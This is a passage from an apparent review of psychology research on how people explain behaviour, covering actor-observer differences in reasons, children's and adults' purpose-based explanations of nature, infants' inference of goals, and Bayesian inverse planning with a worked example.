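They tested it against three predictions from Malle's theory. The first was that actors would give more reasons and fewer causal histories than observers, because actors can remember their reasons and because reasons make them look free and rational. Knobe and Malle give the example of a student explaining why she tidied her desk. "I thought it would help me study" sounds more like a free choice than "I am compulsively neat" or "my parents always made me keep things organised". The second was that actors would give more belief reasons and fewer desire reasons than observers, because a stranger can often guess what someone wants but not the details of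 what she believes. The third was that actors would leave out "I thought" more often than observers leave out "she thought", because someone who sees dry plants, for example, thinks about the plants and not about her own belief.

In the first study, 139 students recalled the last time they had tried to explain their own behaviour and the last time they had tried to explain someone else's. They gave 438 explanations. For intentional behaviours, they gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories when explaining their own behaviour, and 0.70 reasons and 1.14 causal histories when explaining someone else's.

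Actors and observers might have recalled different sorts of behaviour, so in the second study the researchers chose the behaviours, such as telling a lie or giving to charity. For the third study, they recorded conversations and picked out the unprompted explanations. The later studies used surprising acts, conflicts with friends or family, and stories from people's lives. The table gives *d* for each prediction, with positive values for differences in the direction the theory predicted.

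| Study | More reasons from actors | More beliefs from actors | Fewer "thought" verbs from actors | Classic: person or situation | Classic: traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recalled explanations | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2. Behaviours chosen by researchers | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 3. Conversations | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 4. Surprising acts | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
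| 5. Conflicts | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.00 | -0.29 |
| 6. Personal stories | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.42 | -0.05 | -0.43 |
| Pooled with further studies | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Malle's three predictions were right about the direction of the effect in every study, although the results for "thought" verbs in the last two were not statistically significant. The 1.20 in the first study is based on few belief reasons, so the pooled figure of 0.45 is a better guide. The effects predicted by the classic claims appeared in one or two studies and then vanished or reversed. This is strong evidence that sorting explanations into person and situation misses the main differences between actors and observers.

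The results also qualify McArthur's older conclusion that people look inside the person for causes. When her students were told that George had mistranslated a sentence, and nothing else, they overwhelmingly blamed him rather than the difficulty of the sentence. People in the later studies also looked inside the person, but about two-thirds of all explanations cited mental states, such as thoughts, wishes and feelings, and only 5% cited stable traits. People may still infer traits that they don't mention. Malle points out that "attribution" can mean either inferring a trait from behaviour or explaining the behaviour, and these studies measured only explaining.

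### Knowing more and being kinder

Knowing less about a person doesn't seem to explain why observers give fewer reasons. In the fourth study, people gave no more reasons for the acts of someone they knew well than for those of a stranger, though they chose which acts to explain and may have picked ones they understood. In the fifth study, people described a conflict they had been in and explained what the other person had done, and strangers listened to the recording and explained the same behaviours. Those who knew the person gave no larger a share of reasons than the strangers did. Malle and colleagues suggest that getting to know someone reveals their personality and past as well as their reasons, so it doesn't favour either kind of explanation.

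Motivation seems to matter more. In the last study, strangers listened to someone's story and then explained that person's behaviour. The experimenters asked some of them to make the person look as good as possible. These observers gave many more reasons, and the gap between them and ordinary actors was only a fifth of the usual size. They had no extra information, so observers apparently can think of reasons but normally don't make the effort. The experiment did not check whether these reasons were correct. It was also small, with 29 pairs of actors and observers, and the increase in reasons narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

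When experimenters asked actors to make themselves look good, the actors did not shift towards reasons, so vanity may not be why actors give so many. They may simply remember their reasons. They also cannot invent reasons freely, because other people check them. Malle imagines Anne telling Ben that she went to the kitchen to get water for his plants. Ben might reply that she has never cared about his plants, that the plants aren't dry, or that it is four in the morning.

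In the study of conflicts, observers who knew the agent gave more belief reasons than strangers did. For example, one woman said she would be staying for two nights. A stranger explained that she was just letting the other person know. The person she was talking to explained that the woman thought another night would be more convenient, since she had plans with a friend on Saturday morning. But knowing the agent made no difference to belief reasons in the fourth study, and neither did wanting to flatter the agent in the sixth. Malle and colleagues infer that observers give more belief reasons only when they both know the agent and want to be kind. This is a guess based on comparing studies that also differed in other ways, and they say it needs a direct test.

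Verbs like "thought" follow another pattern. Observers who had been present when a stranger acted left these verbs out as often as actors did, perhaps because they had seen the same things the stranger saw. But that comparison included only 14 observers of strangers. The flattering observers in the last study used such verbs more than other observers did, which is odd if the verbs only express doubt. The researchers suggest that the verbs can also justify an action. For example, saying that a man grabbed a child because he thought a car was coming defends him even if there was no car.

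### Feelings and actions

Actors and observers also differ in what they want explained. Malle reports that in students' records of their daily thoughts and in three twentieth-century novels, 73% of the behaviours people wondered about in themselves were unintentional, while 67% of those they wondered about in others were intentional. People usually think they know why they did something on purpose, but may be puzzled by their own moods. They care about other people's deliberate acts because those acts are revealing and can affect them.

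In conversation, the difference between what actors and observers explain disappears. An actor who explains herself to someone else is answering an observer's question, so she mostly explains her deliberate acts, as observers do. Malle suggests that some quarrels last longer because the partners want to discuss different things. One wants to talk about how hurt and angry she felt, while the other wants to know why she yelled.

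Researchers could think people are explaining the same behaviour differently when they are actually explaining different behaviours. Knobe and Malle consider an experiment in which people explain why they were nervous and why their conversation partner was. They point out that people may explain a feeling in their own case and fidgeting in their partner's.

### A classification with seven categories

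Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, instead sort explanations into seven categories: goals, dispositions, temporary states, actions, outcomes, events, and attributes of whatever the person is responding to. The same categories describe both the behaviour and its explanation, so explanations can form chains. For example, Matthew carries an old lady's bag because he wants to help her (a goal), he wants to help because he feels sorry for her (a temporary state), and he feels sorry for her because he is kind (a disposition). Malle would call the goal a reason, and would usually treat the pity and the kindness as its causal history.

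In the first experiment, 50 psychology students each explained 20 behaviours, such as telling a lie, failing a driving test and having a flooded basement. At least two of three raters agreed on a category for 91% of the explanations. In the second experiment, 22 students had ten seconds to think of a particular type of explanation for each behaviour. When the model linked that type to the behaviour, they succeeded for an average of more than two behaviours out of three. When it did not, the average was 0.64 out of three, and the students took about a second longer.

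So people do expect certain kinds of behaviour to have certain kinds of explanation, but the model is less informative about deliberate acts. In the model, goals cause actions, but only 28 of the 184 classified explanations of actions cited goals, while 60 cited temporary states. Böhm and Pfister can accommodate this because, in their model, states cause goals, which cause actions. But once such causal chains are allowed, the model excludes only two of its seven categories as explanations of an action. Its temporary states also include both beliefs and moods, so "he thought she needed help" and "he was bored" would go in the same category, even though the first describes what an agent took into account and the second describes what merely affected him.

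The results do offer some support for the classic claim about actors and observers. Observers cited dispositions 99 times and actors 47 times, while actors cited attributes of the thing they were responding to 164 times and observers 87 times. This may be because all the participants were imagining the situations. Malle's meta-analysis had found the classic difference when events were hypothetical. Someone who knows only that "Matthew" tells a lie has very little to base an explanation on except his character.

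### Coders and students

All of these results depend on people sorting explanations by hand. For Malle and colleagues, the hardest distinction was between reasons and causal histories, where agreement between coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). One of their examples of a causal history is that Brian took drugs at a party because a bunch of other people did. But if Brian noticed the others and decided to join in, that was his reason. Coders can't tell from the sentence whether he did, so they have to guess. Random errors would make the gap between actors and observers look smaller than it is. But coders can usually see whether people are explaining themselves or others, and their expectations might influence how they resolve unclear cases.

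A further limit is that Malle and colleagues studied only North Americans, mostly undergraduates, and expected actors to flatter themselves partly because Westerners tend to. Other researchers have used their coding scheme in Latvian and Japanese, so the categories at least seem usable in other languages. It is harder to say whether actors and observers differ in the same ways everywhere. Some psychologists think that people in collectivist cultures treat members of their own group much as Westerners treat themselves. If so, Malle and colleagues predict, explanations in those cultures should differ between insiders and outsiders rather than between actors and observers. People should then explain a cousin's early departure from a party much as they would explain their own.

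## When do people explain by purpose, and do they overuse it?

A guest who says that the woman left the party in order to sleep is describing her goal. If he says that a corkscrew has a sharp tip in order to pierce the cork, he is describing the tip's function, not something the corkscrew wants. Saying that people have hearts in order to pump blood describes a function in the same way. But if he says that it is raining in order to water the gardens, he is crediting the weather with a purpose that science gives no reason to think it has.

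English has one phrase for all these claims, but people may think about them in different ways. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, compares 13 attempts to classify thinking about purposes. He concludes that people reason differently about things with functions, creatures that pursue goals, and agents that also form beliefs and change their plans. Any of these ways of thinking can go wrong. For example, thin sheets of melting ice and light winds push some stones along the ground in Death Valley, California. The stones leave long, almost straight tracks, as if they had chosen the shortest route to somewhere.

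### Hearts, corkscrews and rocks

A goal can explain an action because the agent had the intention first. Functions are more puzzling, because a heart has no intentions. Larry Wright, the philosopher who treated goals as shorthand for earlier causes, gave an analysis in 1976 that covers both. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, state it as two conditions. An effect explains a thing by purpose when both of these are true, and only then:

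- the thing produces the effect, and
- producing that effect is why the thing is there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. People have hearts because their ancestors' hearts kept them alive by pumping blood, whereas the thumping did nothing to spread hearts through the population. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and thumping is not, even though doctors find the sound useful.

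Somebody made the corkscrew because things of that shape pull corks, so it passes the test as a device for pulling corks. A scratch on its handle might also help the host tell it from her neighbour's, but the scratch has no function, because it would be there whether or not it helped her.

A pointed rock meets only the first condition. Animals can scratch themselves on it, but erosion would have made it pointed even if no animal had ever come near it.

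Lombrozo and Carey use the term *consequence etiology* for the kind of history that Wright requires, a causal process that is sensitive to the effects of what it produces. Examples include deliberate design, natural selection, and learning from reward, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever because doing so has brought food.

Wright's analysis may count too many things as explanations by purpose. Suppose the pointed rock lies on a path, and its point has cut the hands of everyone who tried to move it. Cutting hands is a consequence of the point, and the rock is still there because it cuts hands. This meets Wright's conditions, but few people would say that the rock is there in order to cut hands.

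Other philosophers, such as Robert Cummins, think the heart's function is to pump blood because that is what it contributes to the body now, whatever its history. If a working heart formed by chance this morning, its function would be to pump blood on Cummins's view but not on Wright's. Cummins's view accounts well for "hearts are for pumping blood", but it has trouble with "people have hearts because hearts pump blood", since what a heart does now cannot explain how it got there. People give explanations of that second kind, so Lombrozo and Carey took Wright's analysis as their guide to what ordinary people think.

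### Sally's caves

They tested it on 36 Harvard undergraduates, each of whom read three short stories. In one, Sally owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in the caves and like the large ones best because they echo. The story had three versions. In the *design* version, Sally enlarges all the caves to make them echo. In the *indirect* version, she notices that tourists prefer the large caves but does not know why, and she enlarges the rest. In the *accident* version, she enlarges them by mistake while making them safer. The students decided whether "because larger caves produce audible echoes" was a true answer to the question of why Sally's caves are large.

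In the design stories, 86% of students accepted the answer that cited the function, compared with 50% in the indirect stories and 17% in the accident stories. Other students read matching stories about satellite dishes and cats' ears. Acceptance depended on how the thing had come to have the feature, with no detectable difference between caves, artefacts and parts of animals. Every story involved a person altering something, so students might have treated even the caves as artefacts. If so, they should also have accepted functions in the accident stories, but they rarely did, even when the altered object was an ordinary artefact.

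The indirect stories are a problem for Wright's account. If large caves had not echoed, tourists would not have preferred them, and Sally would have left the others alone. The echoes therefore helped to bring the large caves about, but half of the students still rejected the explanation. Lombrozo and Carey found in a further experiment that misunderstanding of the causal story was not the reason. Three more experiments suggested that people also want the process to follow a predictable pattern. People who want echoes can be expected to make places that echo, but Sally got her echoes through a coincidence of tourists' tastes and her own ignorance. This extra requirement would also solve the problem of the rock on the path.

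One weakness is that the answer students judged began with "because" rather than "in order to". Someone who agreed that Sally's caves are large because large caves echo might mean only that the echoes were a cause. If the answer had been "in order to produce echoes", fewer students would probably have accepted it in the indirect stories, where Sally knows nothing about the echoes.

Lombrozo and Carey propose more generally that explanations serve to pick out information people can use elsewhere to predict or change what happens. They call this *explanation for export*.

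### The driver and the closed road

Lombrozo later argued more specifically that purposes are useful because they identify causes that produce the same effect even when circumstances change. Suppose a man drives home from work over a bridge every evening. If the bridge is closed, he takes the ring road, and if there is an accident there, he tries the back lanes. An observer could explain each turn by the signs and traffic he met, but that explanation would be no use the next day. "He is going home" holds for every route, because his intention keeps him heading home when one route is blocked. A ball rolling down the same street, by contrast, stops if something blocks its path.

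Lombrozo and Vasilyeva illustrate how a goal can be reached by different means with an example from William James, in which Romeo will find a way to Juliet whether he has to climb a fence or wade through a river. Lombrozo used this idea to explain her 2010 finding that people judging causes care less about physical connection when the events serve a goal. The particular means matters less if the end would have come about some other way.

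The account can extend to the functions of things that cannot find a way round obstacles themselves, such as corkscrews, although the flexibility then lies in the process that made them. If steel becomes too expensive, a corkscrew's makers can use another metal, and the result will still pull corks. Natural selection, too, has produced eyes by several different routes.

The kind of explanation people give also affects what they infer afterwards. Lombrozo told people about invented flowers called holings, which contain a chemical that makes them bend over, so that passing field mice spread their pollen. She asked why holings bend over. People who answered with the purpose were more likely than others to judge whether a new flower was a holing by whether it bent over. In a follow-up, asking people what purpose the bending served had the same effect, so the explanation seems to have guided the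 classification.

If purposes carry this sort of information, believing in a mistaken one should lead to false expectations. Someone who really believed that rain falls to water gardens, for example, should expect more rain when the gardens are dry.

### Children and pointy rocks

Most Western adults today find it absurd to explain a mountain by its function, but people have not always thought so. Aristotle held that rocks fall to reach their natural place and that plants have leaves to shade their fruit. The idea that climates and landforms were part of a habitat planned for living things strongly influenced European science until at least the eighteenth century.

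Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, asked whether children explain nature by purpose. In earlier studies, preschool children had told her that mountain peaks were "to climb" and lions "for walking", even though she had said they could answer that a thing wasn't for anything. She then tested 16 undergraduates and 48 American schoolchildren in first, second and fourth grade, whose average ages were about seven, eight and ten. They saw pictures of prehistoric animals and of natural objects found nearby, such as a pointy rock and a still pond, and chose which of two explanations made more sense to them. For the rock, the physical explanation was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. The other explanation gave a purpose, which for half of the participants was to stop animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them, and for the other half was to let itchy animals scratch.

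For the non-living things, first graders chose the purpose 71% of the time, second graders 75% and fourth graders 57%, compared with 11% for adults. Eleven of the 16 adults never chose a purpose, whereas every first and second grader did at least once. Guessing would give 50%, so the fourth graders preferred purposes only slightly overall. They favoured purposes that served animals (69%), but not purposes that served the rock itself (44%).

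The children may have thought they were playing make-believe, so Kelemen began a second study by describing, in physical terms, how scientists think clouds form, and asked a new group of participants to think like scientists. Only the fourth graders' answers shifted at all.

The psychologist Frank Keil had concluded instead that children use purposes to explain only living things and artefacts. He asked children why plants and emeralds are green. Second graders preferred a purpose-based explanation for the plants but a physical one for the emeralds. Kelemen objected that Keil's purpose-based explanations used phrases such as "it helps there be more of them". Only living things normally benefit from help, so the children may have been reacting to the wording.

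Her own materials have problems too. "So that" can mean "with the result that", and animals can in fact scratch themselves on a pointy rock. A child may also reject "bits of stuff piled up" because it does not explain why the result is pointy. And each group had only 16 children, which makes the percentages unreliable. In the first study, first graders explained animals' body parts by purpose only 53% of the time, less often than they explained rocks that way. No theory had predicted this, and it did not recur in the second study. But the gap between children and adults was large and appeared in both studies, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

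In a review from the same year, Kelemen (1999) traced the bias to children's early understanding of intentional behaviour and of artefacts. By about their first birthday, infants expect agents to pursue goals, and they later see people use all sorts of objects for a purpose. A child who knows that cups have handles for people to hold, but knows nothing about erosion, may suppose that rocks have points for a similar reason. Kelemen called the result *promiscuous teleology*. As Lombrozo and Vasilyeva report, Kelemen and Cara DiYanni later found that children who explained more of nature by purpose were also more likely to believe that someone or something had made it. The correlation fits Kelemen's account, but it doesn't show whether children infer a maker from the purposes or the reverse.

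### Adults in a hurry

Kelemen came to think that adults keep this habit and only learn to overrule it. If so, it should reappear when they have no time to think. In *The human function compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked adults to judge whether explanations were correct. One group had to answer very fast, another had slightly longer and a third had no time limit. The two hurried groups accepted more unwarranted explanations by purpose, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. They made no more mistakes than the third group on control sentences, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes.

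Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tried the same approach on physical scientists, whose profession explicitly rejects such explanations. The scientists also accepted more unwarranted explanations by purpose when they had to answer quickly. In a follow-up study described in The Psychologist, a British magazine, time pressure had the same effect on humanities academics. They accepted fewer unwarranted explanations than college students did, but no more than the physical scientists. So a long education seems to reduce the tendency, but whether it is in physics or literature does not seem to matter much. People who think less reflectively also accept more explanations by purpose, according to research that Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) cite. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that such explanations may take less mental effort.

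Evelyn Rosset similarly proposed that people judge human actions to be intentional by default, which she called the *intentionality bias*. In a 2008 study, she gave people sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe a deliberate act or an accident, and asked them which it was. Those who had to answer quickly chose "on purpose" more often. In Malle's theory, people look for reasons because they have judged an act to be intentional, so a bias in that judgement would push them towards goals before they had considered anything else.

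However, Rosset's hurried readers may have answered "on purpose" because of how people normally use the sentences they read, without assuming that actions in general are deliberate. When people say that someone set a house on fire, they usually mean arson, and they would normally mention it if the fire was an accident.

### Sugar, poison and jellyfish

If people assume by default that outcomes are intended, we would expect them to blame others too much for accidental harm and too little for failed attempts to cause harm. Davenport and Coley (2025) tested this prediction in two studies in *Means to an end*.

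The first included 157 psychology students, after the researchers excluded 58 who failed attention checks or did not finish. In one story, a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee. She either thinks it is sugar when it is poison, and the friend dies, or thinks it is poison when it is sugar. The other story involved kayaking among jellyfish. Participants said whether the act was permissible and whether the person deserved punishment. They also judged nine scientifically mistaken statements of purpose as true or false. For both tasks, half had to answer within two seconds and the rest had to wait ten seconds before answering.

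The hurried students accepted an average of 5.86 of the nine mistaken purposes, compared with 4.52 for those who had to wait. This again fits the idea that people accept purposes more readily when they have less time.

The moral results were much weaker. Before the stories, half of the students had read a text about explanation by purpose, which Davenport and Coley hoped would make them more inclined to explain that way. Instead, those who read it accepted fewer mistaken purposes than the control group (4.66 compared with 5.55), perhaps because the text covered where such explanations do not belong. Among students who had to wait, those who had read the text were also less likely to judge an act by its outcome, which looks like the predicted link between purpose and blame. But the text made no difference among students in a hurry, and it did not change how often students correctly said what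 the person in the story had meant to do. Students who accepted more mistaken purposes also did not judge by outcome more than others.

In the second study, 134 adults recruited online did the purpose task either before or after the moral task, with no time limit. The order had no effect on their moral judgements. People who accepted more unwarranted purposes found accidental harm less permissible, but the correlation was only 0.25 in size, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Davenport and Coley found no such relationship for attempted harm or punishment.

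They conclude that a bias towards purpose is unlikely to influence judgements of this kind strongly. Many participants blamed someone for what they knew was an accident, and they may have thought the person careless. The studies do not rule out a fleeting impression of intent. The stories stated what each person believed, and participants could take as long as they liked over the questions about intention. Rosset's sentences did not state anyone's beliefs, and some of her participants had to hurry, so the two sets of results are compatible.

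### Is purpose the default?

Kelemen interprets the speed effect to mean that people explain by purpose by default and suppress this tendency when they have the knowledge and the time, but the results have other possible explanations.

Hurried participants in Kelemen and Rosset's study did not accept more of the false physical explanations included as controls, which suggests that hurry doesn't simply make people agree with more of what they read. Agreement also cannot explain the answers of the children Kelemen studied, because they had to choose between two explanations.

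Loose reading is harder to rule out. The sentence about the sun mistakes an effect for a reason, but it links two things that are related, because the sun's warmth does nurture life. Freezing floodwater has little to do with the formation of hills. A hurried reader who checks only whether the two halves of a sentence belong together will accept the first and reject the second, without holding any view about what the sun is for. Fairer control sentences would reverse cause and effect without suggesting a purpose, as in "the wind blows because the trees sway". If hurried people accepted those just as often, the results would show carelessness about the direction of causes, not a special liking for purposes. Few adults who accept that rain falls to water plants seem to expect more rain in a drought, which also suggests that they do not mean it literally.

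Some people mean purpose explanations literally. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva report that adults who believe in God or in "Gaia", the Earth as a kind of living agent, accept more scientifically unwarranted purposes, and that this holds for professional scientists too. Someone who thinks that God made the sun to warm living creatures is correctly applying Wright's conditions to a world they believe has a designer. But religious belief can't explain why a person gives different answers at different speeds, since such beliefs don't change within seconds. Davenport and Coley cite a study in which believers in such agents and atheists accepted different numbers of purposes only when they had time to think. This suggests that the two groups have similar first reactions, and that believers see less reason to correct theirs.

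People might also learn to see purposes in nature from their culture. Most of the early participants lived in the United States, where Christianity has spread the idea of a designed world. Rottman (2017) chose China as a test because its philosophical and religious traditions are very different. Schachner, Kelemen and colleagues conclude that the bias extends to modern, secular China, and so is not just a product of cultures shaped by the Abrahamic religions. This is good evidence that the bias doesn't depend on religious teaching of that kind, but weaker evidence that it is innate, because children everywhere grow up surrounded by artefacts and by adults who ask what things are for.

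Casler and Kelemen (2008) compared two groups of adults from the same Romani community in Romania. Those with little or no schooling accepted more purposes for non-living nature than their schooled neighbours or American adults did. This suggests that people don't have to learn to see purposes in rocks, since one might then expect schooling to increase the tendency. But adults who have never heard of erosion may choose a purpose because it is the only answer offered that they understand. In that case, "default" is a fair word for what people fall back on when they lack a better explanation, or the time to recall one, but it does not imply a built-in belief that nature has aims.

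## How do people infer the goal or belief behind an action?

People rarely announce why they are doing something, so onlookers have to infer the purpose from what they see. The same action can serve different purposes. Wertz and German (2013), in *Theory of Mind in the Wild*, give the example of someone opening a refrigerator, who might want the milk, the juice or a beer, or might be checking what to buy. Infants seem to make simple inferences about people's purposes before their first birthday.

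### The jumping ball

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants a cartoon in which a small ball jumps over a rectangle to reach a large ball. After the infants had watched this several times, the experimenters removed the rectangle. The small ball then either made the same jump or went straight to the large ball. The infants looked longer at the jump, as if it surprised them, even though the straight path was the new movement and infants usually look longer at something new.

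A control group had seen the same jump with the rectangle standing behind the small ball, where it blocked nothing. These infants showed no clear difference in looking time, so the jump was not simply more fun to watch. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes a later study in which nine-month-olds behaved like the 12-month-olds. In another version, infants could not tell whether the ball moved by itself or had been thrown, and the result was the same.

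According to Csibra, infants connect an action, a goal and the physical constraints by assuming that the action is an efficient way to reach the goal. Someone who knows two of the three can infer the third. For example, 12-month-olds watched a big ball follow a small one, taking a detour whenever the small one slipped through a narrow gap. Both balls then left the screen, so the infants never saw the chase end. When the experimenters widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour. When the experimenters revealed the rest of the scene, infants looked longer if the big ball went straight past the small one, which had stopped. They seem to have inferred that the big ball was trying to catch the small one.

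Infants also take constraints into account when they imitate people. In a study that Csibra describes, 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most copied her if her hands were free, but only a minority did if she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. The infants who didn't copy her apparently understood that she had used her head only because her hands were busy.

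The title of the 1995 paper described infants as taking Dennett's intentional stance, but the researchers later decided that the results could be explained without it. Csibra and Gergely (1998) illustrate the alternative in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only the road and where the chicken ends up, while "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire to the chicken. They propose that infants start with explanations of the first kind, which treat an action as the most justifiable way to reach a goal in the real situation.

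Explaining an action by the real situation fails when someone acts on a mistake. If a man searches an empty box for his keys, his search makes sense only in an imaginary situation where the keys are in the box. Csibra and Gergely think children learn to treat such imaginary situations as the person's beliefs, and unachieved goals as the person's desires. They admit that the looking times are also compatible with infants attributing desires from the start. They think otherwise mainly because infants could interpret goals months before the earliest signs, as of 1998, that children understood mental states.

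### Max's umbrella and Max's chocolate

Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, also think that young children can understand actions without thinking about beliefs, but describe this understanding differently. Suppose Max takes an umbrella. An adult might say that he wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will help. They suggest that a young child explains his action by the facts that getting wet is unpleasant and that an umbrella prevents it. Those facts give Max a good reason to take the umbrella, and the child can see this without considering what Max thinks.

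Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) argue in *The practical other* that the goal has to be worth achieving, which Csibra and Gergely's view does not require. They object that an action can be efficient without having any point. Their view also helps explain why toddlers pick up things that adults have dropped and are reaching for. Similarly, if it would be bad for Max to get wet, a child who notices the rain has a reason to tell him. But the view is less convincing for infants watching cartoons, because it is not obvious what would be good about a small ball reaching a large one.

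A child who considers only the facts, like Csibra and Gergely's infants, will misjudge someone who is mistaken. In a standard test, somebody moves Max's chocolate while he is out, and most children under about four say he will look for it in its new place. Perner and colleagues think older children ask what Max would have good reason to do *if* the chocolate were still where he left it. They therefore predict that children's answers about false beliefs will depend on their ability to reason about what would have happened in other circumstances.

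One test used a story that is hard even for seven-year-olds. A mother puts sweets on a high shelf, which her tall son can reach but her small daughter cannot. The son takes them to his room. Children are then asked where the sweets would be if the daughter had come instead. The correct answer is on the shelf, but most children say the daughter's room. In another version, the mother mistakes her son for her daughter, and children are asked where she thinks the sweets are. They tend to give the same wrong answer.

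This fits the prediction, but both questions require children to ignore where the sweets really are and remember that the girl can't reach the shelf. Children who find this hard could fail both questions even if they don't use one kind of reasoning to do the other.

Perner and colleagues also predicted that young children would have trouble understanding competition, because two players' goals cannot both be desirable if there is only one correct view of what is desirable. In a game where children collected beads, those who passed a false-belief test stole beads from other players two and a half times as often as those who failed. Another possible explanation is that the children who passed were better at strategy in general.

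### Do the infant findings replicate?

Studies of infants are usually small, so a surprising result may be a fluke. The best evidence on the jumping ball comes from pooling many such studies. Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, combined 15 papers on infants' expectation of efficiency, covering 1,020 infants. Infants looked longer at inefficient actions (*d* = 0.43), but not in the control conditions, where the agent had never been efficient. Wik also found signs that journals had favoured positive results.

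*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of events, including objects that float in mid-air as well as agents that act oddly. Across 76 studies and 1,899 infants, infants looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, an effect size of 0.29. Two corrections for publication bias reduced this to 0.17 and 0.23. Reactions to new sights and to unexpected events varied with different factors, which counts against the common objection that infants are just reacting to what looks new. Infants who got used to the first event faster reacted more to new sights but no more to unexpected events. The two analyses share some experiments, so they are not independent confirmations.

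New experiments with large samples have had worse results. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first decade of the ManyBabies collaboration. Its first project confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song way adults talk to them, but several later projects found no effect or the opposite of what the researchers predicted. None of the first four projects repeated the jumping-ball experiment.

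Two of them did test how infants and toddlers understand agents. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) repeated a famous 2007 experiment in which infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down. In the new study, only 49% of the infants who saw these scenes chose the helper, about what would be expected by chance. Other infants saw characters push an inanimate object up or down, and 56% chose the one pushing it up, which was not reliably different from chance either. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tracked where people looked before an agent acted. The 703 adults looked in different places depending on whether the agent was knowledgeable or ignorant, but the 521 toddlers did not show the predicted difference. In pilot studies, though, toddlers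 had looked ahead to where the agent's goal would take it.

Csibra and Gergely would expect this pattern if children understand goals before they understand what others know. But the toddlers may have understood ignorance without showing it in their eye movements. Even the evidence that infants anticipate goals is mixed. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, found in several labs that infants anticipated the path an agent had taken before rather than its goal. So the case that infants expect efficiency is fairly good, but it rests mostly on how long they look after an event. McMillan and colleagues point out that a long look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

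### Working backwards from an action

Csibra and Gergely's principle identifies the actions that fit a goal, but it gives no way to choose between two goals that both fit. *Inverse planning* does this with probabilities. Planning starts from a goal and finds actions that would achieve it, while inverse planning starts from the actions and infers the goal. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

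The left side is the probability that someone has a goal, given what she did. The right side multiplies the probability that she would act this way if she had that goal by how probable the goal was beforehand. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for each goal and then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a woman is walking to one of two cafés, A or B, and is equally likely to be going to either. If she turns left at a junction, the trip to A takes 4 units of effort and the trip to B takes 6. Turning right reverses these numbers. People don't always take the easiest route, so a left turn suggests that she is going to A but doesn't prove it. Models usually capture this by assuming that an action is more probable the less effort it takes. Under the *softmax rule*, each action gets a weight of exp(−sensitivity × effort), and its probability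 is its share of the total weight.

If her goal is A and the sensitivity is 1, turning left has a weight of e⁻⁴, or about 0.0183, and turning right has a weight of e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. She therefore turns left with a probability of 0.0183 / (0.0183 + 0.0025) = 0.88. If her goal is B, she turns left with a probability of 0.12. The cafés were equally likely at first, so a left turn raises the probability that she is going to A from 0.5 to 0.88. A second left turn with the same costs raises it to 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98.

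The inference depends heavily on the sensitivity. If it is 0, she ignores costs and turns at random, so an observer learns nothing from her turns. If it is 3, a single left turn makes A more than 99% likely.

Now suppose the observer knows that café A is closed today, but does not know whether the woman knows. The observer then has to consider every combination of her preference and belief. Assume that each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 0.25, and that she will settle for B if she knows that A is closed.

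| Her favourite | Her belief about A | Chance of turning left | Probability after one left turn | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It is open | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| A | It is closed | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B | It is open | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B | It is closed | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The figures are rounded. After two left turns, the observer can be fairly sure that she prefers A and wrongly thinks it is open. The two conclusions depend on each other, because if she preferred A but knew it was closed, she would have turned right. The calculation does not explain how she came to think A was open.

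The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed this approach and compared it with people's judgements. In one test, participants watched cartoons of a student looking for lunch among food trucks. In one cartoon, he can see a Korean truck but walks past it to check a parking space behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which is absent. The model gives the same result, because the detour is worthwhile only if he likes Mexican food best and thinks the truck might be there. Across many such cartoons, the model's estimates closely matched people's ratings, though more closely for desires than for beliefs.

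### What people will pay for something

Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues extended the idea from whether people have a goal to how much they value it. In their *naive utility calculus*, observers assume that people choose whatever gives them the greatest reward minus cost. Liu (2017) notes that classical economists make a similar assumption.

For example, if the woman walks to A, which takes 6 units of effort, when she could have walked to B for 4, she presumably values A at least 2 units more than B. The next day, roadworks raise the effort of reaching A to 9, and she goes to B, so the extra value of A is at most 5. An observer who only counted her visits would conclude that she liked the cafés equally.

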